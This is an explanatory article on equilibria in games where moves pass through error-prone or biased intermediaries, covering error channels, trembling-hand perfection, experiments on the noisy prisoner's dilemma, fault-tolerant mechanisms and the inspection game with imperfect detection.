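# Equilibria of games played through noisy or biased human intermediaries

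## How an intermediary changes a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the choices of others as well as its own. Often one party chooses a move and another carries it out, though textbook models assume that the same party does both. For example, a transit authority plans patrols that officers carry out, shareholders choose a pricing policy that a manager applies, and an adviser recommends a course of action that a client may follow only in part. Designers of controls for AI systems similarly depend on people when they give a human overseer the power to approve, correct or stop what a system does. The intermediary may make a mistake in carrying out the move, choose badly, be biased or have different goals, so a prediction that assumes players carry out their own moves may fail. How well the prediction holds up depends on the kind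 and size of the error.

### Two principals and two intermediaries

When two players each name a move and have someone else carry it out, each player is a principal and the person or body that carries out the move is an intermediary. In other settings, an intermediary relays or judges the move. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran almost exactly this game in a laboratory for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, with software as the intermediary. Their players faced a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating took 2 points from the cooperator and gave the other player 8, while defecting changed neither player's score. Two cooperators therefore earned 6 each, two defectors earned 0, and a lone defector earned 8 while the cooperator lost 2.

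Formally, a game consists of players, a set of moves for each player, and a numerical payoff to each player for every combination of moves. Players may also randomise, and a probability distribution over a player's moves is called a mixed strategy. A best response is a strategy that earns a player at least as much as any other, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. In a single round of the dilemma above, defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

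The software executed the opposite of a player's chosen move with probability 1/8, and all the players knew this. A rule that gives the probability of each executed move for each intended move is called a channel. Payoffs depend on the executed moves, so a player has to average over the possible outcomes. If both players intend to cooperate, both moves go through with probability 49/64, and each player gets 6 points. Exactly one move flips with probability 14/64, and a given player then gets 8 or −2 with equal probability, which averages to 3. Both moves flip with probability 1/64, and each player gets 0. Each player's expected payoff is therefore 5.25 points.

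| Intended moves (own, other's) | Own payoff without errors | Own average payoff, error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 6 | 5.25 |
| Cooperate, defect | −2 | −0.75 |
| Defect, cooperate | 8 | 6.75 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0.75 |

The right-hand column is itself a complete payoff table, and the same step works for any game. Write K₁(x₁|a₁) for the probability that the first intermediary executes x₁ when told to play a₁, and K₂ for the second intermediary's channel. If the two err independently, player i's payoff in the new game is

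û_i(a₁, a₂) = Σ K₁(x₁|a₁) · K₂(x₂|a₂) · u_i(x₁, x₂),

where u_i is the original payoff and the sum runs over all pairs of executed moves. So a channel that everybody knows turns the old game into a new ordinary game with averaged payoffs. Nash's theorem applies to it as before, and no new notion of equilibrium is necessary.

The new game can still have different equilibria. In a single round of the dilemma, errors only shrink the gain from defecting from 2 points to 1.5, because an order to defect raises the chance of an actual defection from 1/8 to 7/8 instead of from 0 to 1. But Fudenberg and colleagues had the same pairs play repeatedly, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In repeated play, the threat of later retaliation can make cooperation an equilibrium. When the benefit of cooperation is 3 points instead of 8, errors at a rate of 1/8 leave permanent defection as the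 only equilibrium. Players in that treatment cooperated 32 percent of the time, compared with 49 to 61 percent where the payoffs allowed a cooperative equilibrium.

### What the players know about the channel

The players in that experiment knew the error rate but saw only each other's executed moves. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2013) repeated the experiment but also showed players the intended moves, while errors still affected the payoffs. Cooperation returned to its level in games without errors, and in theory it also becomes an equilibrium again, even at the low benefit. Much of the loss of cooperation in repeated play therefore seems to have come from doubt about intentions, and less from the errors themselves.

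When a channel sometimes flips moves, it is hard for a player to conclude that a defection was accidental. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) show that if the channel flips moves with probability ε, a player who sees one defection should attribute it to error only if they were already more than 1−ε sure that the other side meant to cooperate. At an error rate of 1/8, that threshold is 87.5 percent, which is a lot of trust to place in a stranger. They also simulated learning programs that draw this inference. Paired with a partner that copied the last move it saw, the programs coped at every error rate. Paired with each other, they kept up cooperation at an error rate of 5 percent, but between 10 and 15 percent it collapsed to about a quarter of rounds, as each program's retaliation made the other more likely to infer that defections were deliberate.

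All this assumes that the principals know ε. If they don't know how reliable the intermediaries are, but assign the same probabilities to the possible channels and have no private information, they can also average payoffs over the channels, and a single round is again an ordinary game. If they have different information, each principal's best move can depend on beliefs about the other's beliefs, which averaging payoffs does not remove. For example, if one principal has heard that the other's officer is careless, her best move depends on whether the other principal knows this too and on what he thinks she has heard.

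### Slips, imperfect choices and other aims

A tremble is an error whose probability does not depend on how much harm it does. For example, an officer trembles if they have a one-in-fifty chance of misreading any given line of the schedule. *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) defines perfect equilibrium using trembles whose probability shrinks towards zero.

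People who choose imperfectly often confuse two options of nearly equal value but seldom pick a disastrous one. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, modeled this pattern as quantal response, in which people choose better options more often, so costlier errors are rarer. A precision parameter, λ, sets how closely choices follow payoffs. Choices are random when λ is zero and approach exact best responses as λ grows without limit. One cannot specify the error rates of a quantal-response channel before the analysis, because they depend on the payoffs at stake, which depend on how the other people in the game err. One therefore has to solve for errors and strategies together, and McKelvey and Palfrey show that a consistent solution always exists.

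Systematic bias is error in a consistent direction, such as an officer always leaving the last station on the route unvisited, so it does not average out over many patrols. If the bias is a fixed habit, it can still be modeled as a channel, and a principal who knows about it can sometimes correct for it by ordering something other than what she wants. This stops working when the bias comes from the intermediary's own aims, because the intermediary then responds to the situation and is in effect another player. *Games Played Through Agents* (Prat and Rustichini, 2003) studies an arrangement of this kind, in which several principals each offer several agents money that depends on what the agent does, and the payments are part of the equilibrium.

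An intermediary that makes mistakes can look the same from the outside as one with different aims. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the example of self-driving cars that choose routes for their passengers. A car may take the motorway when its passenger would prefer the sea view, because its objective differs from hers. It may also take a worse route because it cannot calculate the best one. A better route planner would fix only the second problem. The paper measures the two separately, as alignment (how similar the preferences of principal and agent are) and capability (how close the agent comes to a best response under its own preferences).

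### How much error an equilibrium can absorb

For trembles, a short calculation gives a safe limit on the error probability ε, below which a principal should still give the equilibrium order. Payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each of the two players has one definite move in equilibrium. The margin m is the least a player can lose by deviating. Each intermediary independently replaces its order with probability ε, and the replacement does not depend on the order.

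Start with her own intermediary. If he replaces her order, it makes no difference what she said, so those cases cancel out of the comparison. That leaves the cases in which her order goes through. With probability 1−ε the other side's move also comes out as planned, and following the equilibrium is then worth at least m more than deviating. With probability ε the other side's move is something else, and following may then be the worse choice, though by no more than 1, since payoffs span only that range. Following is therefore certain to remain best whenever

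(1−ε)m − ε ≥ 0, that is, whenever ε ≤ m/(1+m).

The limit is one in six for a margin of 0.2, a little under 5 percent for a margin of 0.05, and only one half even for the largest possible margin, 1.

The test is cautious, because some equilibria survive error rates well above its limit. Mutual defection in the laboratory game has a margin of exactly 0.2 after rescaling (2 points out of a range of 10), which gives a limit of 1/6. The software in that game flipped moves rather than replacing them blindly, but the same limit holds for flips in a game with two moves, and the flip rate of 1/8 is below it. A player in a single round should still defect at any flip rate below one half, since defection is better against either move. In other games, the equilibrium fails as soon as the error rate passes the limit. Suppose two firms choose between standards A and B and earn 1 each if they match, while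 in a mismatch the firm on A gets 0 and the firm on B gets 0.8. Both choosing A is an equilibrium with margin 0.2. If every replaced order becomes B, then ordering A and ordering B have the same expected payoff at ε = 1/6, and B is better above that rate.

The test guarantees nothing when m = 0. This is a serious gap because every equilibrium in which someone truly randomises has a margin of zero, since a player is willing to mix two moves only if they give the same expected payoff. Some zero-margin equilibria do survive errors, but other methods are needed to identify them. The test also assumes that the replacement move does not depend on the order. If an intermediary's errors are harmful when the order is cautious but harmless when it is bold, the effect of errors in the principal's own channel no longer cancels out. With a further loss of up to 1 whenever her own order fails, the same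 calculation can guarantee that an equilibrium with a margin of 0.2 survives only if the error rate is below about 8.7 percent.

The inequality means that following is best for anyone who thinks the other side's move has at least a 1/(1+m) chance of coming out as planned, which is five in six when m = 0.2. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) introduced the general idea. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's move is a best response whenever that player gives probability at least p to the others playing their part.

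An equilibrium with a comfortable margin can still fail because of what players believe about one another. *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1995) describes a game in which three players each choose heads, tails or a safe option, and each player's payoff depends on that player's own move and the move of one neighbour. The only equilibrium is for all three to play safe. Its margin, rescaled, is 1/8, so the test allows independent replacements up to one in nine, and a direct calculation allows one in four. Yet the paper constructs situations in which players never play safe in any equilibrium, although the payoffs are almost certainly the ones just described. In some circumstance, whose probability can be as small as one likes, one player is bound to choose something other than the safe option. A second player, in a circumstance where that seems likely,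 does better by switching too. A third player then switches because the second seems likely to, and the switching continues in this way through every circumstance that can arise.

Doubt about the other side's officer differs from trembling because the players' information can be correlated. Kajii and Morris show that if the players' information about one another is independent, every strict equilibrium (one with a positive margin) survives a sufficiently small doubt. They also show that an equilibrium survives small correlated doubts if it is p-dominant and the players' required probabilities add up to less than 1. A margin m alone can never establish this for two players, because the required probability it gives, 1/(1+m), is at least one half for each. The margin test therefore applies to separate slips at a known rate, but not to rumours about the other side's officer.

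### Wanting the right thing and getting it

The margin test gives an incentive guarantee, which is a result that a player wants to behave in the intended way, for example that an AI system prefers to defer to its overseer or to tell the truth. An outcome guarantee is a result that harm stays below a stated level or that welfare stays above one. At the edge of the test, with m = 0.2 and ε = 1/6, both principals still give the right orders, but the chance that both orders go through unchanged is only 25/36, about 69 percent.

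*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) draws a closely related distinction. An equilibrium is resilient if those who deviate do not gain, and immune if their deviation does not hurt the others. In one example, players sit at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group of any size gains by leaving, so the equilibrium is resilient to deviations by any group, but it is not immune to even one departure, which cuts the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0.

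A small tremble at Halpern's table can break up many meetings even when each person still has an incentive to stay. Suppose each of 50 people intends to stay but leaves by accident with probability 1 percent. A person who stays finds all 49 others still there 61 percent of the time, so staying is worth about 1.22 on average, more than the 1 from leaving. Yet about two meetings in five break up. With 70 people, the chance that all the others stay falls just below one half, so staying is no longer better than leaving.

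A game can limit the damage a dishonest intermediary does without making the intermediary more honest. A shop does this when it never keeps more than $200 in the till, which limits what a dishonest cashier can take. Sometimes the game's structure sets the limit. According to work by Gradwohl and Reingold cited in *Does Nash Envy Immunity* (2017), an honest player's equilibrium payoff in certain large games hardly changes as long as the number of faulty players stays below a threshold.

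If two principals keep to their equilibrium orders, trembles can cause only a limited average loss. Both orders are carried out with probability (1−ε)², so on a scale from 0 to 1 neither principal's expected payoff can fall by more than 2ε. No such limit holds in general when the players' strategies are themselves slightly suboptimal. Sourbut and colleagues consider agents who fall short of a best response by some small fraction of what they could attain. They prove that for any such fraction, however small, there is a game in which every exact equilibrium gives all the players their ideal payoff while some near-equilibrium leaves them close to the worst. In that near-equilibrium, each agent does almost as well as it can given the others' strategies, but those strategies keep its payoff low. The loss is manageable again if all the near-equilibria of a game lie close to a true one, which has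 to be checked for each game.

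## Selten's trembling hand: when any move may slip

Game theorists first used trembles to rule out equilibria, rather than to measure how much error an equilibrium can withstand. Some Nash equilibria hold only because every player is certain that the others will never make an unplanned move. To exclude them, Selten proposed in 1975 assuming that every move happens by accident with some small probability, and keeping only the equilibria that remain as this probability shrinks to zero.

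### The perturbed game

Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each earns 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, since a player who switches to A alone still gets 0, but it is an odd prediction because B never earns anything. Now suppose one player means to choose B but plays A by accident with probability ε. The other player then earns ε on average from choosing A and 0 from choosing B, so A is better even if ε is one in a million. The margin at (B,B) is zero, so the margin test guarantees nothing, and the smallest tremble destroys the equilibrium. (A,A) has the largest possible margin and survives.

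Selten's construction does the same for any finite game. Every move at every decision point gets a minimum probability above zero, and players may use any mixed strategy that meets these minimums. With a minimum of 1 percent in the example, the only equilibrium of the perturbed game is for both players to choose A 99 percent of the time, the most the minimum allows. An intermediary who ignored his order 2 percent of the time and picked a move at random would have the same effect. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games as the minimums go to zero.

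At least one perfect equilibrium always exists. Nash's theorem still applies to each perturbed game, because the minimums only remove the edges of the set of mixed strategies. A sequence of equilibria, one for each perturbed game, may not converge, but a strategy is a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, so some subsequence must (Dán 2025, *Computational Game Theory*). Payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. For games with several stages, Selten's proof requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did.

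The definition requires only one sequence of trembles that leads to the equilibrium. Other sequences may lead to different equilibria, and much of the later argument about perfect equilibrium comes from this.

### Threats that a slip may test

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to open a shop in a town where a chain already trades. If the firm stays out, it earns 0 and the chain earns 2. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each 1, or start a price war, which gives each −1. In one Nash equilibrium, the chain threatens a price war and the firm stays out. The threat doesn't reduce the chain's payoff because the chain never has to act on it.

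Now suppose the firm's staff open the shop by mistake with probability ε. A chain that plans to fight then earns 2ε less on average than one that plans to share, so the chain should plan to share, however small ε is. The firm anticipates this and enters, as long as it expects the chain's managers to fight by mistake less than half the time. Entry followed by sharing is therefore the only perfect equilibrium.

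An idea Selten introduced in 1965 also removes this threat. It requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that is a self-contained game, and he renamed it subgame perfection in the 1975 paper. It fails when players cannot see exactly what has happened. Suppose the firm can enter with a large shop or a small one, and the chain has to set its prices before it knows which. The chain's decision then no longer begins a self-contained game, so subgame perfection does not test it and allows the empty threat, even if a price war is the worse choice against both kinds of shop. Trembles still remove the threat, because any chance of entry makes planning a price war worse for the chain. Every perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect, but the reverse does not hold.

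Selten represents a player as a team of agents, one for each decision point, so that slips at different points are independent. The agents all have that player's payoffs. He calls this the agent normal form. It resembles a principal with a different loyal officer at every post, where one officer's blunder doesn't make the next officer any more or less likely to blunder.

### Which slips are likelier

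Adding a useless move to a game can change which equilibria are perfect. Dán reproduces an example by Roger Myerson that adds a third move, C, to the game above. The game is symmetric, so the table shows only a player's own payoff.

| Own move | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| C | −9 | −7 | −7 |

C never does better than B, so neither player has a reason to plan it, but the possibility of slipping to C can sustain the equilibrium in which both play B. Suppose the other player means to play B but slips to A with probability a and to C with probability c. Playing A earns a − 9c and playing B earns −7c, so B is at least as good whenever a ≤ 2c. If slips land on C at least half as often as on A, then (B,B) is perfect in the larger game, although it was not in the smaller one.

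In 1978 Myerson proposed proper equilibrium to deal with this. It requires worse slips to be much rarer: if one move has a lower payoff than another, its probability can be at most ε times the other's, and ε then goes to zero. Near (B,B), slipping to C loses about 7 points and slipping to A loses almost nothing, so c can be at most εa. The condition a ≤ 2c then fails once ε is below one half, so (B,B) is not proper. Myerson showed that every finite game has a proper equilibrium and that all proper equilibria are perfect. Quantal response also makes worse errors rarer, but it gives them definite probabilities instead of sending them to zero.

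Theorists also disagree about whose slips a player should allow for. Jean-François Mertens illustrated the problem with an election in which two players vote in secret on which of them will do an easy task. Both get 1 if the task goes well and 0 if it goes badly. If both name the same person, that person does it. If each names himself, one of them is chosen at random, and if each names the other, an outsider does it without fail. A player who trusts himself loses nothing, and may gain, by voting for himself. But in Selten's perturbed game, he has to count his own future slips. If he expects to botch the task 2 percent of the time and the other player 1 percent, he does better to vote for the other player. The same is true at 0.02 and 0.01 percent, so this vote remains his choice in the limit, where neither player makes mistakes.

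Voting for the other player is then a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Blume and Meier point out in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (2019) that Selten's perfect equilibria exclude dominated strategies in games written as a single payoff table but can include them in games with several stages. Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, from 1984, avoids this problem by having each player allow for past slips and for the others' future slips, but not for his own future ones. Under quasi-perfect equilibrium, both players in Mertens's election vote for themselves.

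Selten's version may be better for a player who acts through an intermediary. A principal whose officer botches one task in fifty has good reason to count those errors when she decides whether to volunteer him. Van Damme's version suits a player who carries out her own moves and trusts herself not to slip.

### What a vanishing error says about an error of 5 percent

Myerson's game and Mertens's election both support the objection that the answer depends on which trembles one assumes, and usually nobody has checked those assumptions against how people err. One reply is that the choice of trembles seldom matters. Pimienta and Shen's *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* shows that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium coincide in generic games, meaning for all but exceptional payoffs. Sequential equilibrium requires each player to choose well at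 every decision point, given reasonable beliefs about how play got there. But payoffs can be exceptional by design. In Mertens's election, every correct performance of the task pays exactly 1, whoever does it, and those ties make the game an exception.

Others reply that perfect equilibrium does not depend on anyone actually slipping. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) derive both perfect and proper equilibrium from beliefs that a player might hold as a ranked list of theories about what the others will do. The player uses a lower-ranked theory only to break ties that the higher ones leave. Someone who is sure that the other player will choose B, and whose second theory is that the other will choose A, should choose A. Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, links perfect equilibrium to nearby games in which the payoffs are slightly different and a player may, with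 small probability, be of a type that behaves in some fixed way. With generic payoffs, the equilibria that such games can approximate are the perfect equilibria of the original game's payoff table.

None of this helps much when the error rate is 5 percent. Any equilibrium with a positive margin is perfect, even if the margin is only 0.04, but the margin test covers an equilibrium with that margin only up to an error rate of 3.8 percent. In a game like the choice between two standards, the equilibrium does fail above that rate.

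The limit can also discard an equilibrium that holds at realistic error rates, as Fudenberg and colleagues found in their repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using the strategy they call Grim2 cooperates until two rounds in a row contain a defection by either side, and then defects for good. At the highest benefit from cooperation, both playing Grim2 is an equilibrium if the error rate is between 3.32 and 27.78 percent, but not if it is zero. Without errors, a player could defect in the first round without ending cooperation. With errors, an accidental defection in the next round could then trigger permanent defection, but this risk deters the player only if accidents are common enough.

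When the error rate is known, it therefore makes more sense to solve the perturbed game at that rate than to take the limit. Doing so achieves most of what Selten wanted without any refinement. In Fudenberg and colleagues' noisy games, accidental flips can produce any sequence of moves, so an empty threat lowers the expected payoff of the player who makes it, and every Nash equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium.

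### How small errors accumulate

In repeated play, a rare slip can lower payoffs for a long time. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Under the standard payoffs, each player earns 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Without errors, two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each per round forever. If one defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, while the first copies the other's earlier cooperation. They then keep taking turns to defect, and each averages 2.5 per round. The next slip either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection, where each earns 1 per round.

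The long-run average does not depend on how rare the slips are. Each move copies the other player's previous move, which copied an earlier one, and so on back to the start, with a probability ε of reversal at every step. After n steps, the probability that the move at the end of such a chain is cooperation is

p_n = ½ + ½(1−2ε)ⁿ,

which falls towards one half for any ε above zero and below one half. The two players' moves in a given round belong to separate chains with independent errors. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are therefore equally likely, and each player's average is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

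A lower error rate only postpones the decline. At 5 percent, the expected payoff in the tenth round is about 2.57. At 1 percent, it is 2.90 in the tenth round but 2.38 by the hundredth. A small enough error rate is therefore nearly harmless in a short relationship, but in an endless one any error rate above zero lowers the average payoff from 3 to 2.25.

Generous tit-for-tat fixes this by forgiving some defections at random. Each act of forgiveness can end a feud, but forgiving too often makes defection profitable. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points from the defection and loses 3 if the other player retaliates. If players are patient and errors are rare, retaliating against at least two in three defections is enough to deter this, so a player can safely forgive at most one in three.

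Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by accident accepts the punishment. She cooperates in the next round even though she expects retaliation, and she does not retaliate in turn. Both players then return to cooperation. She gets 5 and then 0, while the other player gets 0 and then 5, so each ends up only 1 point below what two rounds of cooperation would have given. The table compares long-run average payoffs per round when both players use the same rule.

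| Error rate | Tit-for-tat | Generous (forgives one in three) | Contrite | Both always intend to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.25 | 2.97 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| 5% | 2.25 | 2.86 | 2.90 | 2.95 |
| 12.5% | 2.25 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 2.86 |

Contrition does slightly better here, but it requires more information. A player has to know that her own move misfired, and both players have to agree on which moves took place. If one player mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, he punishes the other, who has nothing to be contrite about and takes the punishment for an unprovoked attack. Generosity works even if the players disagree about who defected first.

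### How people handled the errors

Fudenberg and colleagues ran their experiment with 384 volunteers at Harvard, in 18 sessions between 2009 and 2010. Participants played an average of about eight rounds with each partner. In sessions with an error rate of 1/8, the benefit of cooperation was 3, 4, 5 or 8 points. Other sessions kept the benefit at 8 and had an error rate of 1/16 or zero. The software told players when it had flipped their own move.

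The table gives results from the last four pairings of each session with a benefit of 8.

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Kept cooperating after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

At an error rate of 1/16, players cooperated about as much as they did without errors, because they were much slower to retaliate. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was a mistake. At an error rate of 1/8, slower retaliation was no longer enough, and cooperation fell by about a quarter.

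The researchers also estimated which strategies the players used. With an error rate of 1/8 and a benefit of 8, only about 7 percent played tit-for-tat. About 20 percent waited for two defections in a row before punishing once, a strategy known as tit-for-two-tats, and 23 percent always defected. Against this mix of opponents, tit-for-two-tats would earn 29.7 points per pairing, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat and 21.0 for permanent defection. The researchers did not include contrite tit-for-tat among the 20 strategies they considered, though players had the information to use it.

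Equilibrium theory predicted these choices poorly. Tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium in any of the treatments, because a player can exploit it by defecting every other round, though hardly anyone did. Cooperating whenever both players made the same move in the last round is an equilibrium at the highest benefit, but this strategy had no detectable users and would have earned only 25.4 points. Theory better predicted when people cooperate, since cooperation was much lower in the one treatment without a cooperative equilibrium. In 2016, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study by Fudenberg and colleagues.

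### Guarantees against a fixed number of faulty players

Another approach drops error probabilities and allows up to k players to do anything at all. In *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, Eliaz (2002) calls a set of strategies a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium if each sound player's strategy is a best response when the other sound players follow theirs, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do. With k = 0, this is ordinary Nash equilibrium. When k is the number of other players, each player's strategy must be a best response to anything the others might do. The faulty players can be careless or malicious, and nobody needs to know who they are or how many there are, as long as there are no more than k.

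A mechanism can give players good incentives and still produce a bad outcome. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a best response to any bids by the others. The incentive guarantee therefore holds for any number k of faulty bidders. Yet a single faulty bidder who does not value the item most can win it by bidding above everyone's true value. Eliaz therefore adds an outcome guarantee, which requires the result to be acceptable even when up to k players depart from the equilibrium.

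He proves that a planner can achieve both if there are at least three players, k is less than n/2 − 1, and the planner's criterion for acceptable results meets two conditions. Any result that at least n − 1 players rank first must be acceptable. And if a change in preferences makes a result unacceptable, there must be an alternative that more than k players used to like no better than that result, and that at least one of those players now prefers to it.

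With ten players, k can be as high as three. In Eliaz's mechanism, each player reports everyone's preferences and proposes a result. If seven or more make the same acceptable report, their proposed result is adopted. If exactly six agree, the other four can replace that result, but only by agreeing on an alternative that none of them prefers to it according to the majority's report. At least one of the four must be non-faulty, so three faulty players cannot overturn an honest majority by themselves. The main weakness is that the players have to know one another's preferences. The mechanism can also have bad Nash equilibria that are not fault-tolerant, and Eliaz can only argue that players are unlikely to settle on them.

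If players slip independently, their error rate determines how often the number of faults exceeds a fixed limit. With ten players who each slip 5 percent of the time, more than three slip at once in about one play in a thousand. At 20 percent, this happens in about one play in eight. These figures no longer apply if the slips have a common cause, such as a confusing instruction.

Faulty players can also help others cheat. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) addresses this by combining resilience and immunity, which Halpern's bargaining table example shows are distinct properties. In a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, no coalition of up to k players can make any of its members better off by deviating, whatever up to t other players do, and those t players cannot hurt the rest.

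Their main application is secret sharing, in which each player holds a share of a secret and a certain number of shares are needed to reconstruct it. Everyone wants to learn the secret, but a player may prefer to collect the others' shares and withhold her own. The solution is to deal new shares every round, which encode the real secret with probability α and are otherwise worthless. Players cannot tell which kind they hold until they exchange them, and the exchange ends if anyone withholds a share. Suppose learning the secret alone is worth 3, learning it together with everyone else is worth 1, and not learning it is worth 0. Withholding then earns at most 3α, so players share as long as α is no more than one third. When α is one third, the exchange takes three rounds on average.

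A trusted dealer makes this easy, but Abraham and colleagues show that the players can replace the dealer with messages among themselves. The simplest version requires more than 3(k+t) players to withstand a coalition of k players and t faulty ones, so ten players can withstand a coalition of two and one faulty player. It takes two rounds on average and works without anyone knowing how much the players value the secret. The method can withstand larger coalitions if the designer knows the payoffs. When a coalition can include half the players or more, the method also requires cryptography, and it then guarantees only that nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

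Even these guarantees fail if sending a message lowers the sender's payoff. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern, 2011) gives a short proof for one self-interested deviator and one faulty player. Any useful protocol has a first message, from one player to another. If the recipient is faulty and never communicates with anyone, the sender would have done better not to send it. A robust equilibrium has to be a best response whatever the faulty player does, so no useful protocol can be a robust equilibrium, however many players there are. Designers can avoid this problem by making an assumption about how faulty players behave, for example that they always do the most harmful thing, or by accepting a near-equilibrium. The paper describes a live video-streaming system that accepts a near-equilibrium, in which no user can gain more than 10 percent by breaking the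 rules.

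## The inspection game: inspectors who miss things and choose imperfectly

The margin test guarantees nothing about an equilibrium in which players randomise, and checking on people usually leads to one. Inspecting every day wastes an employer's money when workers are doing their jobs, but they have little reason to do them if she never inspects. Game theorists study this conflict with the inspection game. The employer is a principal, and the inspector is her intermediary, who may overlook a shirker or misjudge when a check is worthwhile.

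### Why some workers shirk in equilibrium

A worker chooses whether to work or shirk, and at the same time the employer chooses whether to send an inspector. The wage is 20, effort costs the worker 8, and a check costs the employer 5. A shirker keeps the wage unless an inspector catches her. If she works, her output is worth v to the employer. The table gives the worker's payoff first.

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
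|---|---|---|
| Work | 12, v − 25 | 12, v − 20 |
| Shirk | 0, −5 | 20, −20 |

No pair of definite moves is an equilibrium. If the worker always worked, the employer would stop checking, the worker would then shirk, and the employer would start checking again. So both must randomise, and each player will do so only if her two moves have the same expected payoff. A check costs 5 and saves a wage of 20 if the worker is shirking, so the employer is indifferent when the worker shirks 25 percent of the time. The worker earns 12 for certain by working and 20 by shirking if the employer doesn't check, so she is indifferent when the employer checks 40 percent of the time.

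This assumes that both players care only about their average points, that they meet only once, and that a shirker who is caught loses her wage but pays no fine. It also assumes that a check recovers the wage but not the lost output. The value of that output, v, therefore does not affect the decision to inspect, and a quarter of workers would shirk even if v were a thousand.

### When a check can miss

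Now suppose a check catches a shirker only with probability d. If the employer inspects with probability p, a shirker loses her wage with probability dp and earns 20(1 − dp) on average. Setting this equal to 12 gives an inspection rate of 8/(20d). A check saves the employer 20d on average when the worker is shirking, so the employer is indifferent when the shirking rate is 5/(20d).

With d = 0.5, both rates double, to 80 percent inspection and 50 percent shirking. A shirker still has a 40 percent chance of losing her wage, because the extra inspections make up for the misses. But inspecting a shirker recovers only half as much on average, so shirking must be twice as common for inspection to be worthwhile. The worker's average payoff stays at 12, and the employer bears the whole loss.

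At d = 0.4, the employer inspects every time and 62.5 percent of workers shirk. When d is lower, a shirker earns more than 12 even under constant inspection, so everyone shirks. The employer keeps inspecting as long as d is above 0.25, because each check still recovers more than it costs, but the checks no longer deter anybody. She can restore deterrence by raising the wage, which gives workers more to lose. When d is 0.3, the wage has to be at least 26.67.

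False accusations weaken deterrence too. Suppose an honest worker who is checked loses her wage with probability f. Deterrence then depends on the difference d − f and fails when this is below 0.4. An inspector who catches 70 percent of shirkers but also accuses 35 percent of honest workers deters nobody, because the difference is only 0.35.

If the inspector instead skips some visits and the employer doesn't pay for those, ordering a check is worthwhile under the same condition as before, so shirking stays at 25 percent. The employer orders more visits, until 40 percent of workers receive one. She can do this as long as the inspector makes at least 40 percent of the visits she orders. Neither a skipped visit nor a careless one catches a shirker, but only careless visits raise the shirking rate, because the employer pays for them.

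Ordinary trembles don't disrupt this equilibrium either. Suppose a coin toss replaces each side's chosen move 10 percent of the time. If the worker plans to shirk 22 percent of the time and the employer plans to inspect 39 percent of the time, the executed rates are again 25 and 40 percent. The players can compensate in this way until coin tosses replace half of all moves, when accidents alone produce 25 percent shirking. The equilibrium can therefore tolerate a lot of this kind of error, even though its margin is zero.

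### Choosing imperfectly

People who misjudge their options are harder to plan around. Suppose the employer leaves it to the inspector to decide when to check. He has her payoffs but judges them imperfectly, and so does the worker with hers. The usual formula for quantal response is the logit:

P(j) = exp(λπ_j) / Σ exp(λπ_k),

where π_j is the average payoff from option j and the sum runs over all the options. Only differences in payoff matter. With λ = 0.2, a person picks the better of two options 55 percent of the time if it is better by 1 point, and 73 percent of the time if it is better by 5. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, explain where the formula comes from. A person adds a random error to the payoff of each option and takes the option that then looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a particular distribution, called extreme-value,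 the logit follows. The errors can be misperceptions, or tastes that the payoff table leaves out.

A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities in which everyone responds by the formula to everyone else's actual probabilities. If s is the shirking rate and p the inspection rate, then with perfect detection

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(8 − 20p))) and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(20s − 5))).

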